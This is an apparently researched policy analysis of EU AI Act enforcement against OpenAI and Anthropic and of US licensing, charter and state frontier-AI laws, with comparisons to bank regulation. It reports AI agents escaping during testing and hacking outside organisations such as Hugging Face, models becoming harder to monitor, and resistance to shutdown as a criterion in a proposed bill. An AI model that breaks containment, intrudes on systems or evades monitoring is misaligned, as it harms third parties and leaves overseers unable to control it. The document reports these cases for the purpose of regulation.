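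One set of requests asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal dialogues. According to Mätzler, the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Companies need not reply to a simple request about an AI system, such as a chatbot, but according to Mondaq, developers of general-purpose models can be fined for ignoring a request about the model itself.

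The Commission did not name the recipients. On 9 October it convened a special meeting of the scientific panel on loss of control over models, where Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to leading developers around the world. News reports that week identified OpenAI and Anthropic among them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the cases as an investigation into agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing the Euronews report, says both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient.

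Bloomberg's sources say the Commission contacted the two companies in October. However, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in November that the Commission had sent one request to all the main developers in August and another to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. The October news was therefore probably about who had received the August request.

The November questions were narrower. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office as the Act requires. But she said the Commission lacked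 a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, partly because the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

If the Commission opens proceedings, it will be investigating a suspected breach and will not yet have established one. On 4 December a spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

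Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers say this puts the summer's tests outside the Act's scope. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* article that called such testing a murky area for enforcement.

The Commission has not published a full legal argument. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this theory, the company would have breached the rules by failing to foresee and prevent the escape, and the hack would be evidence of that failure.

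The AI Act's text gives some support to the theory that its duties apply before a model's release. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and developers may have to notify the Commission before training ends. Both rules would achieve little if developers had no duties until release.

The lawyers can answer that Article 2 decides whether the Act applies, and that Article 55 matters only if the Act applies. They could reconcile the two articles by reading "development" as covering work on models already on sale. The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Commission would struggle to apply it to an accidental escape, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial meant to gather data.

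The exclusion for work before release may apply to some models and not others. It would be much harder to invoke for a model that was already on the market when it broke out, so part of the case could depend on the answer to the Commission's question about which models were responsible.

The companies may also object that the Hugging Face attack happened before the Commission could fine anyone. Their duties were already in force, but they could argue that a new power to fine should not apply to earlier conduct. The Commission could avoid part of this problem by focusing on what the companies did after 2 August, using the answers to its November questions about later changes.

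If the lawyers are right, developers could test their most dangerous models for months without any duty under the Act to keep them contained. Other laws, such as those against unauthorised access to computers, would still apply. Some members of the European Parliament have proposed adding liability rules to the Act to close such gaps.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

When the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the rest as harmful to innovation. Meta had refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act requires. No large Chinese developer was on the list. The Commission has since said that most of the relevant providers have signed.

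The Commission had promised more trust to developers that signed the Code and warned others to expect more requests for information. The Act also requires the Commission to consider commitments made under the Code when it sets a fine.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code of practice but have still received the most detailed questions known so far. Taking part in the informal dialogues seems to have mattered more, at least for copyright, because the 30 or more companies that received the requests about training data had not taken part. Nobody can yet compare Meta's treatment with OpenAI's, since the Commission has not published a list of the companies that received requests.

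The Code could matter more if a case goes further. Virkkunen has said that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. Article 55 requires thorough testing but doesn't mention outside experts, whereas the Code does. The Commission can therefore hold a signatory to its promise of outside testing, while a company that didn't sign the safety chapter could dispute that it had any such duty.

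### Fines compared with revenue

For companies as large as OpenAI and Anthropic, the maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover equals about 11 days of sales.

The burden is lighter for a fast-growing company, because the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year. If a developer's sales rise from €10 billion to €30 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, or 1% of its current sales. A company whose investors are covering large losses might still find that sum painful, but the fine would probably not change its decision about whether to train the next model.

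Restricting a model could cost a developer more than a fine, though it would also cut off European customers. If a developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU had to withdraw all its models there for two months, it would lose about 3.3% of its annual revenue, slightly more than the maximum fine.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, to 2 August 2028. This may look lenient, but legislators attributed the delays to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The new dates are fixed, so companies can't count on another extension if the standards are late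 again.

The postponement did not delay the systemic-risk rules. While legislators were still negotiating, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the postponement would not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, and those powers took effect on schedule. The postponement mainly helped the many companies that build or use AI for particular purposes, while the few developers of the most advanced models kept their original deadline. One would expect the opposite if systemic importance had earned those developers special leniency.

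The Omnibus also made some rules stricter. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The amended Act also lets the AI Office interview people and inspect premises when it investigates AI systems that a developer has built on its own model. A company whose chatbot runs on its own model could therefore face an on-site inspection, as banks do, but the investigation would concern the chatbot rather than the underlying model.

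### How lenient enforcement has been

Staffing is the clearest weakness. In June 2026 the AI Office employed more than 140 people, of whom just over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The research group Pour Demain, whose report Lawfare cites, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small staff can send requests to dozens of companies but would have trouble checking all the answers.

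Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, complained in the autumn that enforcement fell short of what he wanted. Campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote an open letter to EU leaders, asking the Commission to be ready to use everything from its own evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for the means to verify figures such as compute use. Virkkunen's admission that she had learned of some incidents from the press supports their point.

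The effect of US government pressure is harder to judge. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could raise tensions. The *New York Times* reported in September that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more strictly, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. These are reasons for the Commission to be cautious, but none of the reports shows that American objections delayed a request or led it to drop a question. The Commission began questioning American developers while Trump was in office, and Virkkunen has repeatedly said that enforcement will continue.

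The Commission's pace also compares reasonably well with that of bank supervisors. It sent its first requests within a month of gaining the power and its follow-up questions about ten weeks later. Federal Reserve examiners spent more than seven months drafting an informal agreement with Silicon Valley Bank and never delivered it. But the comparison is slightly generous to the Commission, because the Hugging Face attack was already public knowledge, while the examiners had to act on weaknesses that few outsiders had noticed.

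OpenAI and Anthropic attracted attention partly because they disclosed their incidents. Virkkunen has said that other companies had incidents too. If the Commission penalises the two that came forward without finding the others, developers will have a reason to monitor their agents less closely or report less of what they find. A regulator that could detect incidents itself would face less of this problem. The AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on the models, but it is not yet publicly known whether these have produced useful information.

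## US proposals to license or charter AI developers

American politicians and AI executives have proposed licences for AI developers since 2023, usually citing banks, drug makers, aircraft or nuclear power as precedents. A licence would make the licensed activity illegal until an official approved it, and the official could later withdraw the approval. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a developer can release a model without permission, and officials who object must then order it to restrict the model. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore hold up a release under a licence but not under a reporting duty.

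### What a bank charter gives its holder

A group that wants to open a national bank applies to the Comptroller of the Currency with a business plan, a list of managers and evidence that it can raise enough capital. The bank normally needs FDIC insurance too. Once open, it pays for its examinations through regular fees.

In return, the holder can take insured deposits, which are a cheap way to borrow, use the Federal Reserve's payment system, and borrow from the Fed when short of cash. Federal law also overrides some state laws in its favour (preemption), so a national bank can charge customers anywhere in the country the interest rate its home state allows.

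Under an 1864 law, national bank charters expired after 20 years, until Congress made them permanent in 1927. Since then, a bank has not had to show that it deserves to continue, and a regulator who wants to close it for misconduct has to justify closing it.

The AI proposals mostly include the duties of a bank charter without its benefits. None would insure an AI company's customers or lend it money in a crisis. The main advantage of holding an AI charter would be that companies without one could not compete, so the objection that licences protect incumbents deserves a serious answer.

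### Five proposals, 2023 to 2026

| Proposal | Who is covered | What they need in order to operate | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman's Senate testimony, May 2023 | Developers above a certain scale of capabilities | A licence, safety standards and outside audits | A new agency | A suggestion, with no bill text |
| Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, September 2023 | Developers of advanced general-purpose models, and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition | A licence that depends on testing, risk management and incident reporting | An independent oversight body | An outline |
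| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Participation in a federal testing programme before deployment | The Energy Department | Introduced in the Senate, not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Developers of advanced AI | Advanced development stops until a federal agency exists; no release of superintelligence | Congress, then the agency | Introduced in both houses, not passed |
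| National AI Charter Act, October 2026 | "AI companies", not yet defined | A charter that needs reapproval every ten years, and approval of each high-risk system | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more, a new authority for the rest | A framework, not a bill |

Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made his suggestion when a senator asked the witnesses which rules they would write. He wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences, and he said new rules should not hold back small companies or open-source projects. He gave no figure for the threshold. Christina Montgomery of IBM, another witness, preferred to build on existing agencies. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that a European-style system of prior approval would be "disastrous".

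Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the 2023 hearing and published their framework four months later. It proposed an oversight body that could audit licence applicants and whose staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules. The framework also covered models based on their use, so a small company selling facial recognition would have needed a licence, just as OpenAI would.

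The two senators' 2025 bill is narrower. Developers would have to join the testing programme and hand over material such as code and model weights on request. Those that deployed a model without doing so would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. But models would not have to pass the tests, so the government could learn that a model was dangerous and still need another law to stop its release.

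Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further than licensing and ban superintelligence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) summarises their criteria for superintelligence, which include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban would already cover some existing models, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The bill might not cover any model until very late if all the criteria had to be met.

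Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, modelled her framework, the most detailed of the five, on national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Boards would include a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and chartered companies could not run search engines or social media. Google would have to break up to qualify. States could still pass stricter laws, so chartered companies would not get the preemption that national banks have.

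Requiring Congress to approve the largest companies would revive an old and troubled practice. Until the late 1830s, American states granted bank charters one at a time by special act, which gave politically connected applicants an advantage. Michigan in 1837 and New York in 1838 replaced this with general laws that let anyone who met the published conditions open a bank. An AI company worth $1 billion would have good reason to lobby hard before Congress voted on its existence, and less to gain from lobbying an agency that applied written standards.

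The campaign group ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes a more procedural design with three licences. A developer would need one before training a model with more than 10^25 operations, and would have to submit a plan for managing risks and shutting the model down. Data centres and cloud providers would need another if they could perform more than 10^17 operations a second. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would need a third, which the regulator would grant automatically if the application closely resembled one it had already approved.

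About a hundred of the leading AI chips of 2023 would be enough to reach the limit for data centres. A site that size would need more than three years at full speed to train one model at the 10^25 threshold. Such a low limit would make it harder to split a large training run among small sites, but it would also bring many universities and ordinary businesses into the system.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Bills introduced in the current Congress lapse in January 2027 unless it passes them first. Crowell & Moring expect the new Democratic majority to press for rules on frontier models, but consider the scope and timing uncertain under a Republican president. Some bipartisan bills, such as the FRONTIER Act, would impose duties on large developers without requiring a licence.

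### The essays of 30 November 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published his proposals for federal legislation on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable but argues that developers should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles:

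- Companies would assess risks before training a new frontier model, before using it internally and before releasing it, and would publish serious incidents.
- Government agencies or approved outside bodies would test models and audit companies, and officials could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to an employee's.
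- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the regulator could extend the wait.
- Officials could block training or deployment of a model that reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards.

This is not quite a licence, because a developer could go ahead unless officials objected. But the two would be hard to tell apart in practice if the regulator had to finish its tests before release. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and is trying a 14-day version of the waiting period.

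A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own text, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model's average uncertainty about the next piece of text is the same as in a choice among eight equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes it hard to use in a shared rule.

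OpenAI's plan resembles a licensing scheme but names no authority to issue licences. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the text doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Amodei wants Congress to make public officials responsible for setting limits, checking compliance and dealing with violations. Casar still dismissed Amodei's essay, writing that "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

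### Do licences protect the companies that ask for them?

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied to Amodei the same day by attacking Anthropic's lobbying. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* quotes his claim that the "regulatory capture could not be more obvious". Regulatory capture means an industry's leading firms shape its rules for their own benefit. Sacks said Anthropic wanted Congress to define frontier models as those trained with more than 10^25 operations, although the leading models use about 10^27. He added that a start-up adapting someone else's open model of that size would presumably face the same duties.

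The threshold comes from a draft bill that Anthropic wrote and that leaked in October. The essay would leave specific thresholds to the regulator, according to UA.News. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Sacks can fairly judge the company by the text it circulated, but his criticism concerns where to set the threshold. In October he conceded that some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", in a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

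Where the line is drawn matters a great deal, because much of the cost of a licence is the same for every applicant. Suppose that testing, paperwork and lawyers cost $5 million per model. The comparison below sets that against the cost of one training run, using the same chip prices as the earlier estimate for reaching the EU threshold.

| Training compute | Where the figure comes from | Cost of the run | $5 million as a share |
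|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | EU law, ControlAI, Anthropic's draft bill | $14 million | 36% |
| 10^26 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | $140 million | 3.6% |
| 10^27 | Leading models, according to Sacks | $1.4 billion | 0.4% |

Requiring a licence at 10^25 training operations could stop a small developer from trying. At 10^27, a company that can pay for the training run can also pay for the licence. A high threshold therefore removes most of the objection about compliance costs, and a law can raise it as computing gets cheaper. But it would miss efficient models such as DeepSeek-V3, which was well below even 10^25. Legislators could add a capability test for those, but no one could apply it until the developer had built the model.

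Sacks's point about adapted models is easier to answer. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model generally counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A start-up that spends 10^22 operations adapting a model trained with 10^25 uses a thousandth of the original compute, so it takes on no new duties as a provider. An American law could copy that rule.

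Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a harder problem. Jayapal's shutdown requirement, read literally, would forbid publishing the weights of any system it covered. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suggests that the real target of such rules is open models, which may be the strongest long-term competitors of Anthropic and OpenAI. It notes that Hugging Face analysed July's attack with GLM, an open Chinese model, because Claude's safeguards interfered.

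Approval before release matters most for open models, because no regulator can recall the weights afterwards. The least damaging compromise would be to exempt open models below a high threshold and require approval for the few above it. American officials would still have little control over what Chinese developers publish, and if there were fewer American open models, users might switch to Chinese ones.

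The American Conservative also argues that the leading companies lose money on training and would welcome a rule that let them all spend less. This argument is more persuasive than the complaint about paperwork because it applies even if small firms are exempt. But a waiting period that binds only the most capable models gives everyone else time to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that AI needs regulating but notes that Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei called for a slower pace. A leader may want to keep every company in its current position, or may be the only one able to suggest slowing down. Motives are hard to establish, and the proposed text is a better guide to who would benefit.

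According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replied that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the argument over AI is public and voters are wary of the industry. Anthropic had circulated the leaked draft privately, which weakens his reply. But the publicity after the leak supports it, because it soon led one of Anthropic's lobbyists to promise revisions, including to the part on preemption. In his later essay, Amodei asks for federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and for companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply.

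The history of new banks suggests that licensing is only part of what keeps newcomers out. More than 100 banks a year opened in the US before the 2008 crisis, and almost none in the years after it. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2014 that at least three quarters of this fall would have happened without any change in regulation, because interest rates were low and the economy was weak. For frontier AI developers, the cost of a training run is a larger obstacle than a licence would be.

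Sacks prefers lawsuits to approval, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). While attacking a proposed industry-run regulator, he also compared approval before release to queuing at a vehicle licensing office (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). Liability avoids that wait and costs nothing to companies that cause no harm. But a company worth $50 billion that did $500 billion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the rest. An opinion article in Common Dreams argues for licensing on the same grounds, that nobody can pay compensation for a catastrophe on that scale.

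### Could a regulator take an AI charter away?

Officials who revoked an AI company's charter would cut off its customers and have to admit they had been wrong to vouch for it. The history of bank charters shows how regulators behave in that position.

Since 1992, if a court convicts a national bank of money laundering, the Comptroller must start proceedings to end its charter. The Comptroller must consider, among other things, whether the local community would lose adequate banking services, so the law treats a community's dependence on a bank as a reason for leniency. No large American bank has lost its charter this way.

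US prosecutors avoided convicting HSBC because losing its American licence would have been so severe a penalty. In 2012 the bank admitted that it had failed to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money through its American subsidiary, and paid about $1.9 billion to avoid prosecution. Lanny Breuer, who led the Justice Department's criminal division, said that if HSBC had been charged, it would almost certainly have lost its American licence and the banking system would have been destabilised. TD Bank, however, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to launder money. It paid about $3 billion and kept its charter, but the Comptroller barred its American banks from growing beyond $434 billion in assets.

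Small banks have less protection from losing their licences. In 2018 the European Central Bank withdrew the licences of Versobank in Estonia and Pilatus Bank in Malta after money-laundering scandals. Threatening to revoke a licence can also work against a large bank if the licence covers only part of its business. In August 2012 New York's regulator threatened to revoke Standard Chartered's licence to operate in the state, and eight days later the bank agreed to pay $340 million.

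Regulators close banks readily when the problem is insolvency. More than 500 American banks failed between 2008 and 2015, and in most cases another bank took over the customers within days. Regulators can do this because the FDIC has the money, the legal power and a list of potential buyers. AI has no equivalent. A business that reaches several models through one cloud provider might switch in an afternoon, while one that has built its software around a single model could need months of testing before it switched. If a licensing law made no provision for those customers, the regulator would be afraid to revoke a license.

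The closest precedent for Jayapal's ten-year renewals is the Second Bank of the United States, which had a 20-year charter from Congress. President Andrew Jackson vetoed its renewal in 1832. The bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, then cut back lending, partly to show what the country would suffer without the bank, and businesses failed. Congress still didn't override the veto, and the federal charter expired in 1836. So a government can refuse to renew an important company's charter if it is willing to accept the economic damage.

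Fees can weaken a regulator too. Jayapal and ControlAI would each fund their proposed regulator with fees from the companies it oversees. In the years before its collapse in 2008, Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of the budget of its main supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Senate investigators later found that the supervisor had been far too lenient, and Congress abolished it. If equal fees from five developers funded an AI regulator, closing one developer would cost the regulator a fifth of its income. Congress could avoid this by funding the regulator from general taxation.

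Computing contracts add to the pressure. According to the Common Dreams article, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. The non-cancellable part averages about $41 billion a year, which the company would owe even if a regulator had stopped it from training new models. The article called on Congress to require a federal licence before any frontier developer sold shares to the public, with a power to pause that no such contract could override. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, so millions of savers may now have a stake in how any such power is used.

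These pressures are weakest before a model is released, because nobody depends on it yet. If officials refuse to approve a new model, existing customers keep the service they already have, much as the limit on TD's growth left its depositors unaffected. Refusal would still penalize the developer, which would lose revenue and perhaps its lead. The power to approve individual models is therefore probably easier to use than the power to revoke a company's charter, because revoking a charter would cut off all the company's customers at once.

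## US laws and bills that single out the largest AI developers by size

No American law yet requires a company to get a licence before it trains or releases an AI model. Existing state laws are less strict, but they require developers above a certain size to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislators can measure size by the model, usually in training compute, or by the company, in revenue or spending. The best-known argument for measuring the company is based on bank regulation.

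### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that a law on frontier AI should cover a few large companies and all their risky activities. Ball is a policy writer who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale.

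Thresholds based on training compute can miss capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a question at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many larger ones at programming and mathematics, though its training had almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. These models improve when they get more computing time to answer a question, and a count of training operations doesn't include that time.

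Training compute is also getting harder to define. Lawmakers have to decide whether to count runs that crashed and restarted, failed experiments, and computation used to generate artificial training data. If states decide differently, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in another.

Some dangers come from how a company operates rather than from any particular model. A company might lose an important, poorly guarded algorithm to a foreign government, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee meant to stop reckless releases. Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject, at least for now, basing duties on whether a model has dangerous abilities, because companies would then have a reason not to look for them.

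The paper draws its precedent from financial regulation rather than drug approval. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so officials can approve drugs one at a time. A failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, so officials oversee the bank itself. The paper considers AI more like banking because a widely used model constantly faces new kinds of attack and its safety depends on how the company monitors it.

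One proposal would, for example, cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development last year or plans to this year. It gives an estimate of five to ten American companies at the frontier. The proposal addresses who is covered but leaves open how heavy the duties should be, which could range from publishing safety tests to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

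One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot in such a small industry. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities will spread to smaller developers, and admit they have no very good answer to it.

The paper predicts that company thresholds will need changing less often than compute thresholds, which is probably right. But lobbying can move company thresholds too, as it did in 2018, when the asset threshold for banks rose.

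### The state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws combine the two kinds of size.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
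|---|---|---|
| Basic test | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Test for the heaviest duties | Also more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates | Same |
| Main duty of large developers | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
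| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Where reports go | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The frameworks have to address catastrophic risk, which California defines as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage. New York copied this wording, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. New York gave oversight to its bank and insurance regulator, which threatened to revoke Standard Chartered's licence in 2012.

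Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026 to make the largest models more transparent and their developers more accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups it with the California and New York laws, and with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, as part of an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. The governor had not yet signed the bill in June, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with the California and New York laws. By July, members of Congress were listing it among the state statutes they wanted to override.

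These laws are stricter than what other software companies face, but still light. The laws don't let California or New York officials block a release, and a developer that publishes a modest plan and follows it has mostly complied. The penalties are also small. A $1 million penalty equals about 18 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $30 billion a year, while the EU could fine the same company up to $900 million.

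### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July they introduced its frontier safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

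The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Size test | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimum standards; pay for a yearly independent audit; register |
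| Very large | Also more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of such spending over 36 months | Hire a federally licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time |

This is closer to American bank rules than the EU's AI Act is, because the duties rise with size. It also sets a standard that the state laws lack, requiring the verifier to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The aim is sensible, but it runs into the same difficulty as the cost-benefit test for designating insurers.

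The developer hires the verifier, which could encourage verifiers to be lenient. The bill counters this by requiring officials to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier keeps its licence if it can show that it found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

Emergency orders are the strongest part of the bill. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a verifier that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within three days. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, though the company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. It expires after 45 days. A final order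 needs a written finding and lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding.

The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The penalty would be up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying an order and up to $1 million for other breaches. Wilfully disobeying an order would also be a crime.

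Under these time limits, an emergency order lapses if the Secretary does nothing, whereas prompt corrective action, the set of rules for failing banks, makes it hard for a supervisor to do nothing. The Secretary may also decline to act on a verifier's warning. Congress would get a copy of every order, but the sponsors' summary mentions no duty to explain a decision not to issue one. Forbearance would therefore be harder to trace than action, as it was when officials announced a guarantee for Bank of America without a formal determination.

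A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the size thresholds at least every two years, taking account of more efficient algorithms, but could raise them, not lower them. If efficient training makes models below 10^26 operations dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

### Anthropic's draft and the Senate talks

Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, puts the company's June Advanced AI Framework into legislative language. The framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

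Anthropic's draft bill would require testing, published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and regular reviews by outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control.

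The harm threshold is about the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but the procedure is very different. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, and every other federal agency would lose the power to suspend it. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The government lost the MetLife case even though the judge applied a more forgiving standard.

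The judge would also have to consider how much a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. This would make a model that hospitals and banks relied on harder to block than an equally dangerous one with few users. The Comptroller has to weigh similar harms before revoking a bank's charter. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

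There is a reasonable argument for caution about executive power. In June, Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and officials' power to write rules. He adds that these are the powers a hostile president could most easily abuse, so someone who cares about safety might still want to limit them.

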